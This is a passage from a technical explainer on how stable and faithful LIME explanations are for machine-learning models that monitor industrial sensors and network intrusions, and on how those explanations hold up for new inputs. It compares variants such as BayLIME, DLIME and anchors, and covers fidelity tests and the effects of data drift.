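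This approach helps less with tables of sensor readings at the default settings, where the weights are already fairly even. With seven columns and four bins, it would keep each feature in its bin 27% of the time instead of 25%. At a kernel width of 0.5, it would keep each feature in its bin 71% of the time, and all 5,000 samples would count fully. GLIME is therefore most useful to an engineer who wants a truly local explanation.

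### The trade-off between stability and fidelity

Widening the kernel needs no extra computation and usually makes the coefficients more stable, but it can make the surrogate match the model less closely. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) showed this on a model with a single input. As the kernel widened, the CSI rose, but the weighted R² fell because a straight line fits a curve less well over a longer stretch.

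The user gives OptiLIME a minimum R², such as 0.9, and it searches for the widest kernel that still reaches it. In a medical example, the search tried ten random widths and then refined the choice in 30 more steps. It took 123 seconds for one patient and 147 for another. One of the patients needed a narrower kernel, probably because the model was more nonlinear around that patient, and the explanation was less stable as a result. A plant could hardly spend two minutes on every alarm. It could tune the width in advance on past alarms from each type of machine, although a single width wouldn't suit every alarm equally well.

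The trade-off applies only for a fixed number of samples, since drawing more improves stability at any width. It also depends on the ridge penalty, which Visani and colleagues recommend removing. In the image experiments of Tan and colleagues, narrow kernels gave both unstable explanations and an R² near zero, because the penalty shrank the surrogate's coefficients towards zero.

The choice of surrogate involves a similar trade-off. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes linear surrogates as highly stable but too simple, while more flexible surrogates can match the model better but vary more between runs. A plant that switches to a more flexible surrogate should therefore repeat the rerun test.

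### Adding prior knowledge or removing the randomness

BayLIME combines LIME's estimate with a prior, which is an expectation about the coefficients formed before the run. If there is one feature and all samples have the same weight w, the result is

coefficient = [λ · prior + αwn · estimate] / (λ + αwn)

The prior counts as λ samples, and the n new samples count as αwn, where α is higher when the surrogate fits the model's outputs better. Suppose the prior is 0.30 and counts as 200 samples, while the new samples count as 300. If two runs of LIME give estimates of 0.10 and 0.20, BayLIME returns 0.18 and 0.24, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06.

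The prior can come from explanations of similar inputs, another explanation method or a tool that tests the model. Obtaining it is the main difficulty, and BayLIME's benefit depends on it. In 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, BayLIME without an informative prior was as inconsistent as LIME. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior can make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad". In a plant, a prior built from winter alarms could keep summer explanations close to the winter pattern after the data have drifted.

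DLIME, which Zafar and Khan (2019) developed for medical diagnosis, replaces LIME's random sampling with a deterministic procedure, so every rerun gives the same result. It sorts the training records into clusters, finds the cluster that contains the record nearest to the input, and fits a linear regression to that cluster. In tests on three medical datasets, the average Jaccard distance between LIME runs ranged from 9% to 58%, while DLIME's was zero by design.

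Using real records also avoids impossible combinations of sensor readings. But a vendor may not share its training data, and Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate the model poorly where records are scarce, as they would be for a rare fault. The clusters can also be broad. Each of the three medical datasets had only two clusters, so "local" there meant one of two large groups of patients.

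*ITL-LIME* (2025) compared several of these remedies and found smaller differences than the sepsis experiment might suggest. The Jaccard overlap was 0.79 for LIME and 0.97 for S-LIME in one test, and 0.97 for BayLIME and 0.95 for S-LIME in another. DLIME and the paper's own method, which also uses real records, both scored 1. Such comparisons are rare. Knab and colleagues found public code for only about half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME.

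### Why a stable explanation can be useless

A program that prints "vibration, temperature, current" for every alarm would get perfect scores on all three tests. The operator would learn nothing from the list, because it would be the same whatever the model computed.

The published listing of DLIME's algorithm takes the training data and the input but not the model, and it fits the regression to the distances between the records and the input. The paper's text describes fitting the regression to the model's predictions, so the listing may be a mistake. But a program that followed the listing literally would never query the model, and its explanations would still have a Jaccard distance of zero across repeated runs.

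LIME can also repeat a misleading answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) tested LIME on synthetic data with eight features. A decision tree divided the records into six groups, and a different set of three features determined the label in each group. The researchers trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one record from each group. For three of the six records, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the records into groups and missed those that determined the label. For one of these three, LIME found the right features when the researchers drew the samples ten times closer to the record, whereas repeating the original runs would only have made the misleading list look more reliable.

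A stability test can therefore show that a single run is unreliable, but passing it is not evidence that the explanation matches the model. Checking that match requires the faithfulness tests in the next section.

### When features are nearly tied

Some variation between runs is harmless. Zhou and colleagues applied Lasso to the function x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. With 1,000 samples, Lasso selected x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs. The two features matter almost equally, so a display that always put x₂ first would exaggerate the difference between them. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* supports this view, reporting that top-feature lists were generally more stable when the features' scores were easier to tell apart.

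The number of samples needed to separate two features rises steeply as they get closer. Suppose motor current has a coefficient of 0.12 and winding temperature 0.11, each with four equally likely bins, and the surrogate typically misses the model's output by 0.2. If all the samples have about the same weight, a single run puts the two in the wrong order roughly this often:

| Samples | Runs with the wrong order |
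|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 1.5% |

An engineer would probably check both sensors anyway, so showing them as equally important, with the range of each coefficient across runs, is more useful than drawing 20,000 samples to settle their order.

But near-ties cannot explain the sepsis results, because with more samples S-LIME put the same reading first in practically every run for all 50 patients. LIME often missed this clear leader because it had too few samples. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by increasing the number of samples. The ranges of nearly tied features will shrink towards similar values, but if the variation was only noise, one feature will rank clearly first.

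A display might therefore read "bearing temperature 0.20 ± 0.01; motor current and winding temperature about equal, 0.11 to 0.12". The label should make clear that the ranges show only the variation between runs, not the effects of the choice of kernel width or reference data, or of the surrogate's failure to match the model. A misleading coefficient can have a very narrow range. For example, vibration's coefficient of 0.24 for the cold pump would have one with enough samples.

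## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Detecting errors that repeat in every run, such as the one in the cold pump's vibration coefficient, requires a faithfulness test, which compares the explanation with the model's outputs. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) calls this property soundness and suggests measuring it with a score that compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. None of them checks the pump's actual condition, so a faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis would pass them all.

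### Fit on the surrogate's own samples

The lime package returns a weighted R² with every explanation, so this test needs no extra queries. A value near 1 means that the surrogate reproduces most of the variation in the model's outputs across LIME's weighted samples. A low value is often more useful, because it shows that the coefficients leave out much of what the model does. In Patel's experiment, a typical surrogate failed to reproduce around two-fifths of the variation.

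A surrogate can have a high R² and still give one feature the wrong coefficient if another feature dominates. In the earlier example with pressure and a valve, a very large kernel width gave the pressure coefficient the wrong sign. The R² was only 0.31, which would give an engineer some warning. If the model also used a load sensor, and the fault probability were 0.5 higher whenever the load reading stayed in its bin, R² would rise to 0.85 because the surrogate would capture the effect of load exactly. The pressure coefficient would be as wrong as before.

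### Error on fresh samples at several distances

A better test draws new samples at chosen distances from the input, rather than reusing those the surrogate was fitted on. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, did this with the half-moons dataset, 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a random forest on part of the data and ran LIME on three points in different places. For each point, they plotted the surrogate's boundary between the classes, which is the line where its output is 0.5.

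The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. At one point, the line sloped upwards while the nearby boundary sloped downwards. Laugel and colleagues then scattered new points uniformly in circles of increasing radius around each input and measured how well the surrogate predicted the forest's classes. The surrogate was markedly less accurate in the small circles than in the large ones, whereas a local explanation should be more accurate close to the input.

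They attribute this to LIME's sampling. LIME draws samples across the whole dataset and only reduces the weight of the distant ones, so features that matter everywhere can hide features that matter near the input. They describe LIME with binning turned off, but the default bins spread the samples just as widely. In one example, narrowing the kernel turned the line towards the local boundary, but not far enough.

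Their remedy, Local Surrogate, moves the samples to the boundary:

1. Search in a growing sphere around the input until it reaches a point that the model puts in another class.
2. Draw samples uniformly from a small sphere around that point.
3. Fit the surrogate to those samples.

Sampling there makes it likely that both classes appear, whereas a small sphere around the input may contain only one. The table gives the surrogate's average fit near the input, measured by the AUC, which is the chance that the surrogate scores a random sample from one class above a random sample from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

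| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the half-moons dataset, a narrower kernel did almost as well as Local Surrogate, so the evidence for moving the samples comes mainly from the other four datasets. Local Surrogate also has a narrower purpose than LIME. It identifies which features separate a reading from the nearest one that the model would class differently. This makes it suitable for explaining an alarm, but not a forecast of remaining useful life, which has no class boundary. Its uniform sampling in a sphere can also produce impossible combinations of readings from linked sensors.

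A plant could draw 200 fresh samples at each of three distances from the input: within the sensors' noise, within the variation of a normal hour, and across the machine's operating range. These 600 extra queries add 12% to LIME's default of 5,000. The average absolute error is a safer score than the AUC here, because the AUC is undefined when all the samples near the input belong to one class. A small error shows that the surrogate predicts the model's output well for the kinds of change tested. However, the average can be small even when the error is large for one kind of change, such as a rise in a single sensor's reading, and good results on unrealistic samples would not show that the surrogate is accurate on real ones.

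### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. The tests that Schlegel and colleagues ran on forecasts, and Skandali on segments of a series, were of this kind. For a single alarm, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a healthy record from a time when the machine was under a similar load.
2. Copy its value for the top-ranked feature into the alarm's record and query the model, then do the same for the top two and the top three.
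3. Repeat this about 20 times with randomly chosen features in place of the top-ranked ones.
4. Compare the changes in the fault probability.

If replacing the top features changes the output much more than replacing random ones does, the model's output for this alarm depends on at least some of those top features. The measurement doesn't use the surrogate, so a poor fit cannot distort it. The cold pump's explanation fails this test because replacing the vibration reading leaves the output at 0.

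Features that back each other up cause trouble, though. Suppose vibration and temperature are both high, and compare an alarm that needs both readings to be high with one that needs only one of them:

| Alarm fires when | Output after replacing vibration | Output after replacing both | Output for a healthy record given the high vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are high | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is high | 1 | 0 | 1 |

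Replacing vibration doesn't change the output of the either-high alarm, even though high vibration alone would trigger it. With the both-high alarm, replacing vibration turns the alarm off, so an explanation that left out temperature would still pass the test. The last column shows the reverse test, which starts from a healthy record and puts the suspicious readings back one at a time. Both tests are needed to see how the alarm combines the two readings.

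The result also depends on the replacement values, which can create combinations that the model never saw in training. When an engineer uses a deletion test to choose between explanation methods, the test will tend to favour the method that removes features the same way it does.

A stricter version also checks the size of the change, as the lime repository's newsgroup example did. For the hot pump, LIME's coefficients predict that replacing the vibration reading would lower the output by 0.27, but the output falls from 1 to 0. LIME identifies the right sensor but badly understates its effect.

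### Models whose reasons are known

Sokol and Flach list simulated data with known characteristics as a way to check whether explanations are correct. But a model trained on such data may not learn the rule that generated it. Zhang and colleagues knew which features determined the labels in their synthetic data, but the random forest they explained could have learned shortcuts instead. Some of LIME's apparent misses might therefore have been accurate descriptions of the forest.

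The cleaner test uses a model that people can read. In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words the models used. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence for text, where removing a word is simple, but weaker evidence for sensor tables. The result also covers only which features LIME selects, not the coefficients it assigns them.

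Most plants already have hand-written alarm rules that can serve as test models. An engineer can wrap such a rule in a function that returns 0 or 1, and run LIME on it with the same reference data, bins and kernel width as for the trained model. Scoring the sensor names, directions and sizes separately helps, as does including records that don't trigger the rule. With a rule that requires both readings to be high, LIME would name the right two sensors for the hot pump, and testing the cold pump would reveal the misleading coefficient.

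Passing this test shows that LIME, with those settings, can recover reasons of that kind from that plant's data. This is the strongest evidence about the method because the right answer is known. It is only indirect evidence about any particular alarm, since the trained model may be far more complex than the rule, so a deletion test on the alarm itself is still necessary.

### Why a linear surrogate misses combinations and thresholds

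A linear surrogate adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent an alarm that fires only when two readings are high together. These are its outputs for the hot pump at the default settings, without the ridge penalty:

| Sensors still in their top quarter | Model's output | Surrogate's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| One | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

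The surrogate would need larger coefficients to raise its output for the top row, but these would also raise its output for the middle row, where the model returns 0. About 94% of LIME's samples have at least one of the sensors outside its top quarter, so the best fit matches the model more closely on those samples. The error is therefore largest at the input itself, as in the half-moons experiment. The weighted R² is 0.43 for the hot pump and 0.21 for the cold one, low enough to cast doubt on both explanations.

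Still without the ridge penalty, shrinking the kernel width to 0.5 would raise the hot pump's R² to about 0.83 and the surrogate's output at the input to 0.92, but this would require many more samples. If the engineer already suspects that the combination matters, a more direct fix is to add "vibration and temperature both high" as a feature.

Thresholds cause a different problem when they fall inside one of LIME's bins. Suppose an alarm fires when a bearing exceeds 95 °C, the top quarter of readings starts at 80 °C, and a fifth of the values that LIME draws from that quarter are above 95 °C. The coefficient for "temperature in its top quarter" is then 0.20 both for a bearing at 81 °C, where the alarm is off, and for one at 99 °C, where it is on. The error comes from the bins, because the same linear surrogate would match the alarm exactly if a bin edge were at 95 °C. Knab and colleagues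 make the more general point that poor fidelity can come from unsuitable features or poor sampling as well as from too simple a surrogate.

### Trees and neural trees as surrogates

A small decision tree reproduces the hot pump's alarm with three leaves by checking vibration, then temperature. But a tree's output changes abruptly at each split, so two nearly identical readings can get different explanations.

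*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* tries to smooth out those jumps. It fits an ordinary tree to the perturbed samples, converts the tree into a small neural network with gradual transitions in place of sharp splits, and then adjusts the network to match the explained model more closely. The paper compares three surrogates on eight benchmark datasets, none of them from sensors. In every case, the explained model was a neural network with four hidden layers. These are the R² values for five of the datasets:

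| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets but clearly lost on Ames house prices. This is probably because the model's predicted prices were close to a sum of many separate effects, which a linear surrogate captures well but a tree has to approximate in steps. The sampling also mattered, since GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate, scored higher than the neural tree on both breast cancer (0.825) and Ames (0.913). The neural tree's extra flexibility also made explanations less stable in some cases. On the digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations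 fell from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816 with the neural tree.

Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene varied both LIME's surrogate and its sampling in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*. The surrogate was a ridge regression, a decision tree or a random forest, and the samples came from one of five statistical distributions. The traffic came from a simulated organisation with 420 PCs and 30 servers, so the setting was closer to an office than a plant. They trained four classifiers on 32 features and explained one record from each of three traffic classes 30 times per configuration, using 5,000 perturbed samples each time.

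The decision tree reached an R² of almost exactly 1 for all four classifiers with three of the distributions. The forest often scored above 0.90 but fell to about 0.85 in some cases. Ridge regression sometimes scored below 0.20, with a low of 0.047 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree classifier. The choice of distribution also affected how well the top-ten lists agreed between runs. Their Jaccard overlap reached 0.99 in one configuration with Pareto-distributed samples and was 0.71 in one with normally distributed samples.

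The ridge results are good reason for caution about LIME's default surrogate on this kind of data. The near-perfect tree results are much weaker evidence that tree-based surrogates match the model, because the study appears to have computed R² on the same samples used to fit the surrogates, and it reports no limit on tree depth. A tree with no depth limit gives every distinct sample its own leaf, so it would score 1 even if the model's outputs were random numbers. A forest of such trees would typically score above 0.8 on random numbers, because each tree trains on about 63% of the samples and reproduces those exactly. The reported scores could reflect a good match, memorisation or both. The R² values for different distributions are also hard to compare, since each is computed on a different set of samples.

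An operator could not understand a tree with thousands of leaves, even if it fitted perfectly. A sensible approach is to fit a linear surrogate and a tree of depth two or three to the same samples, and keep whichever has the smaller error on fresh samples. The only extra queries needed are those for the fresh samples.

### LIME and SHAP on botnet traffic

In *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, Munilla and Khammas (2026) compared LIME with kernel SHAP on three datasets of traffic from connected devices, including the industrial Edge-IIoT data. They trained three types of neural network and a random forest to recognise attacks, including traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked devices under one attacker's control).

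To stress-test the explanations, the researchers used DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a model predict a different class. It changed the predicted class for 80% to 100% of the records, depending on the dataset and the network. For 100 records from each dataset, the researchers compared the top ten features before and after the change. The last column of the table gives the average overlap between two random lists of ten features.

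| Dataset | Features | LIME overlap | SHAP overlap | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.851 | 0.799 | 0.16 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.431 | 0.319 | 0.09 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.851 | 0.450 | 0.53 |

LIME's top features changed less than SHAP's on all three datasets. (LIME's average and confidence interval are identical to three decimals for Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT, which may be a copying error.) This stability doesn't necessarily show that LIME is more faithful, because a faithful explanation may have to change when the model gives a different class. If the study used LIME's default bins, they could account for much of the result, since a minimal change to the input often leaves readings in their original bins. On BoT-IoT, SHAP's top features overlapped less than random lists would, so they tended to be replaced entirely when the class changed.

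In another test, Munilla and Khammas added a fake feature, unrelated to the attacks, before training the models. After the DeepFool change, LIME's explanations ranked the fake feature at or near the top on all three datasets, while SHAP's mostly kept to the real ones. The researchers conclude that LIME produces more spurious attributions, but their evidence is thin because they give only example charts, without counts. They also don't report checking whether the trained models ignored the fake feature. A model can pick up an irrelevant column by chance, and LIME would then be correct to rank it highly. LIME should give an unused feature a coefficient near zero, so a high rank is a reason to check the model first. Shuffling the fake column across a thousand records and counting how many outputs change would show whether the model uses it.

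SHAP's top features also matched the features that DeepFool had altered more often. The April preprint called this "causal alignment", and the journal version changed it to "feature alignment". The weaker term fits the measure better, because a record counts as a success if even one of the top features was altered. An explanation with one altered feature and nine irrelevant ones would count as a success.

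### When two methods disagree

Sokol and Flach argue that explanations from different methods should ideally be comparable, and that developers should investigate when they are not. Explanations can differ simply because the methods explained different classes or used different reference data, or because LIME had too few samples. It makes sense to rule out these causes before interpreting the difference.

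A remaining disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. For the cold pump, LIME's value for vibration is more than twice SHAP's, and both are correct by their own definitions. The importance of vibration therefore has no single value for this alarm, so an operator should not act on either number as if it were the only correct one.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence too, because the methods share assumptions. In the earlier valve and flow example, LIME's large coefficient for high flow came from a state that the plant cannot reach. For the same normal window, kernel SHAP gives high flow +0.21, because it also combines the high flow with closed valves from other records. High flow looks like evidence for a fault in both explanations because both methods use this impossible combination.

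Disagreements between explanation methods can help engineers decide what to test. If LIME ranks vibration first and SHAP ranks motor current first, an engineer can test the model directly with three queries. The first replaces the vibration reading with its value from a comparable healthy record, the second does the same for motor current, and the third replaces both.

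## Testing whether explanations hold for new samples

The tests so far check one explanation of one alarm, but people also use explanations to draw conclusions about other alarms. An operator who learns on Monday that vibration drove an alarm may read Tuesday's alarm the same way. An engineer who measured LIME's error on 50 past alarms will expect a similar error on the next 50. Both may keep relying on what they learned after a crew replaces a sensor or the plant starts running at a different speed. Evidence for one of these three assumptions is little evidence for the others.

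### Reusing one explanation for the next alarm

A LIME explanation lists coefficients but not the range of inputs they apply to. The kernel width doesn't define that range, because the weights decrease gradually and never reach zero.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows how applying a LIME explanation to a new sample can mislead people. The model classified sentences as positive or negative, and LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". A reader who assumed that "not" was also positive in a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly predict the model's answer.

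Their alternative is an if-then rule. For the hot pump in the earlier example, an anchor would read "if vibration and temperature are both in their top quarters, the model raises an alarm". Two numbers describe a rule A for an input x, where z is a perturbed sample:

- Precision is the share of the samples satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the input, or P(f(z) = f(x) given that A holds for z).
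- Coverage is the share of all samples that satisfy the rule, or P(A holds for z).

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, 0.95 in the paper. Among the rules that qualify, the algorithm looks for the one with the highest coverage. If the hot pump's two sensors vary independently, the search goes like this:

1. Start with an empty rule, which every sample satisfies. One sample in 16 triggers the alarm, so the precision is 6%.
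2. Try adding each condition that is true of the input. Adding either high vibration or high temperature raises the precision to 25%, while a condition on any other sensor leaves it at 6%.
3. Keep the best candidates (ten in the paper) and extend each by one more condition. Vibration and temperature together reach 100%, with a coverage of 6%.
4. Return the qualifying rule with the highest coverage.

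The algorithm estimates these percentages by querying the model. It uses most of its queries on the leading candidate rules and those that could still overtake them, and it accepts a rule only at 95% confidence that the precision is high enough. For tabular data, it fixes the features in the rule and takes all the others from a single row of real data, so those other features keep their natural relationships with one another. LIME's samples don't preserve these relationships.

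For the cold pump, the rule is "if temperature is in its bottom quarter, no alarm", with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. The rule doesn't include vibration, whereas LIME gave vibration a coefficient of 0.24.

When alarms are rare, an anchor for a normal reading may contain no conditions. If a model raises an alarm on 1% of samples, a rule with no conditions already predicts "no alarm" with 99% precision. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this by training their models for tabular data on balanced datasets. The Alan Turing Institute also warns that binning continuous features can create arbitrary thresholds, and that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high. Inputs close to the model's decision boundary tend to get long rules that apply to almost no other inputs.

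### Can people predict the model from an explanation?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The participants looked at ten of a model's predictions, then at one explanation, then at a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases and could answer "I don't know". One model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, and another predicted whether a released prisoner would be rearrested.

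| Explanations seen | Income: answers that were correct | Income: cases answered | Rearrest: answers that were correct | Rearrest: cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
| One anchor | 100% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

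People with anchors usually knew when to abstain. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per income prediction after one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. But they answered far fewer cases. Multiplying the two income columns suggests that people with one LIME explanation got about 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong, while people with one anchor got 43% right and none wrong. Anchors look better where a confident mistake would do serious harm and help is easy to get.

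By contrast, a later experiment by Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found clear evidence that LIME helped people predict a model's behaviour on tabular data, but no such evidence for anchors. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), accuracy in that experiment was 81.9% with LIME, 75.8% with anchors and 70.7% with no explanation, each with a margin of seven to nine points. The two sets of results may be compatible, because the 2018 precision figures count only the cases people chose to answer, and a narrow rule doesn't help with cases outside it.

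In simulations on three datasets, anchor rules had a precision of at least 93% on unseen records, while users who applied LIME's explanations to every record would have been right 66% to 81% of the time. Coverage depended on the model, and the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the records. For one model that predicted rearrest, a single anchor covered 4.8% on average, but ten well-chosen ones covered about half. A plant could build a similar set of rules for its recurring alarms.

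### The cost of finding where an explanation applies

The 2018 paper reports search times of a few seconds to a few minutes. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report worst cases of several hours. They speed up the search by storing rough, widely applicable rules, adapting the one from the most similar past input, and adding conditions until the precision is high enough. With the language model Llama 3 (8B), this was 8.7 times faster and needed 87% fewer samples.

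The method always measures a rule's precision on the new input before reusing it, which is a sensible policy for a plant too. The adaptation step needs care with sensor tables. As published, it replaces a condition with one on whichever feature of the new input has the closest number, so a condition on a temperature of 95 °C could become one on a pressure of 95 kPa. Later steps remove unhelpful conditions and restore the precision, but they could take up much of the time that reusing the rule saves.

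An anchor guarantees a class, so it suits an alarm better than a forecast of remaining useful life. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, instead find a region where a surrogate's output stays within a chosen error of the model's. The region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each sensor. In their experiments, the surrogate had to be accurate in at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence. To confirm this, the algorithm draws at least 459 random points from the box and rejects it if any of them fails. (If more than 1% of the volume were bad, 459 points would all pass less than 1% of the time.)

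The box can also reveal a misleading coefficient. If the surrogate gives a sensor no weight but the model uses it, the box is narrow along that sensor. The method needs many queries, averaging 52,000 to 75,000 for linear surrogates on datasets with 10 to 13 features and 245,000 with 30 features. A server that processes 10,000 queries a second would need about 5 to 25 seconds per explanation. The guarantee also counts every point in the box equally, including impossible combinations of readings, so the 1% of points where the explanation fails could be where the machine usually runs.

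### Faithfulness on inputs nobody has tested

An explainer that scores well on past alarms won't necessarily score as well on future ones, and whether its explanations seem to hold depends on how the engineer measures the error. The simplest measure, point fidelity, compares the surrogate with the model only at the input being explained. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) also measured the error at points around the input. For MAPLE, an explainer that learns its neighbourhoods from real data, the average squared error on one dataset was 0.16 at the inputs and 0.31 around them.

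Two measures take the surroundings into account. Here gₓ is the surrogate fitted at x:

- Neighbourhood fidelity = average over real inputs x of [average over points x′ near x of (f(x′) − gₓ(x′))²]
- Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity = average over real inputs x of [average over points x′ near x of (f(x) − gₓ′(x))²]

Neighbourhood fidelity tests the explanation of a real input on artificial points nearby. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a mirrored version, which generates explanations at the nearby points and tests them on the real input. Both measure error, so lower values are better despite the names. The mirrored version is closer to what an operator does when applying an old explanation to a new reading.

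The two can rank explanations in opposite orders. In the earlier valve and flow example, the model's output was 0.05 except in one impossible state, where it was 0.90. Compare LIME's surrogate, fitted with a very large kernel width, with one that always returns 0.05:

| Surrogate | Squared error on artificial samples | Squared error on real records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Always 0.05 | 0.090 | 0 |

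LIME's surrogate scores higher than the constant on neighbourhood fidelity, because one artificial sample in eight is in the impossible state. The constant scores higher on the mirrored version, because it is exactly right for every state the plant can reach. The mirrored version is therefore probably better for diagnosing machines, while intrusion detection needs both measures because impossible states matter there too.

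### What the generalisation bounds prove

Plumb and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the average neighbourhood fidelity can be on new inputs. With probability 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ average error on n tested inputs + C · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where C is an upper limit on the variance of the model's output within any neighbourhood. For a model that returns a probability, C is at most 0.25. Suppose an engineer tests 200 inputs and finds an average squared error of 0.010, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.10. At 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.022, so the expected squared error on new inputs is at most 0.032, a typical error of 0.18.

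The bound assumes that each surrogate is the best least-squares fit in its neighbourhood, and that the tested inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones. It also assumes that the model doesn't depend on the tested inputs, so the engineer should use records from outside the training data. Independence is hard to achieve in a plant. For example, 200 hourly readings from one episode of fouling are closer to one independent case than to 200.

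Li and colleagues deal with a different risk. MAPLE and similar methods fit all their surrogates to one shared set of real records, so the surrogates can overfit those records. LIME can always draw more artificial samples and query the model again, so it doesn't have this problem on its own sampling distribution. For m shared records, their bound has the form

mirrored error on new records ≤ mirrored error on the shared records + a constant · ρ · R · ln m

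R measures how flexible the surrogates are and typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It ranges from 1, when they all coincide, to √m, when none overlap. When ρ reaches √m, it cancels the benefit of more records and the bound becomes useless. This can easily happen with many sensors, since neighbourhoods rarely overlap in high dimensions.

The theorem assumes that the model's output is bounded and that the records are independent and come from one distribution. The engineer must also fix the model and the neighbourhoods beforehand, using other data. The theorem limits only the average error, so a few alarms could still have very poor explanations. In experiments on public regression datasets, the gap in error between shared and new records mostly narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened, and over some ranges the error on new records fell while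 the error on shared ones rose. Very small neighbourhoods are therefore a poor choice for an explainer that will be used on new records.

Neither bound applies after the data have drifted, because both assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

### Faults outside the reference range

Faults and attacks are often a problem because they involve extreme readings, and many of these readings fall outside the range of the reference data. The theorem in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* doesn't cover such inputs.

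The SWaT dataset, from a small working water-treatment plant, is a good example. According to *DAICS* (2020), the dataset contains seven days of normal operation, which researchers use for training, and four later days with 36 attacks. *Unsupervised Learning Based Robust Multivariate Intrusion Detection System for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes one attack in which the attacker holds a valve open so that the water level in the first tank rises above its permitted maximum of 800 mm.

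Suppose a detector with seven sensors raises an alarm whenever its level sensor reads above 800 mm, and the reference data cover a week in which this never happened. LIME puts a reading of 950 mm in the top bin without a warning, but draws all its replacement values from within the reference range, so only the unaltered input among the 5,000 samples triggers the alarm. At the default settings, all seven sensors then get a coefficient of about 0.001. An operator would see them as equally unimportant, although the level sensor fully explains the alarm. Kernel SHAP keeps the exact reading and would give the level sensor the full attribution of 1.

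A simple precaution is to compare every reading with the minimum and maximum in the reference data before running LIME. If a reading falls outside that range, the engineer can turn off binning and centre LIME's random samples on the input, or add reference records from beyond the limit, perhaps from a simulator.

### Outdated bins, new sensors and new modes

Drift can also distort explanations of readings that stay within the range. Imagine a model whose fault probability rises by 0.01 for every degree of bearing temperature. In the winter reference data, the bins have average temperatures of 57, 62.5, 67.5 and 73 °C, and the top bin starts at 70 °C. In summer, all these figures are 10 °C higher. With a very large kernel width, a summer reading of 74 °C gets these explanations:

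| Reference data | Bin containing 74 °C | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | Top quarter | +0.11 |
| Summer | Second quarter | −0.03 |

Both rows use the same model and the same reading. With winter bins, an ordinary summer temperature looks like evidence for a fault. Both coefficients describe the model correctly, but relative to different baselines, so the display should show the period the reference data covers. Updating the reference automatically is also risky, because a slowly developing fault, such as fouling, would gradually become part of "normal".

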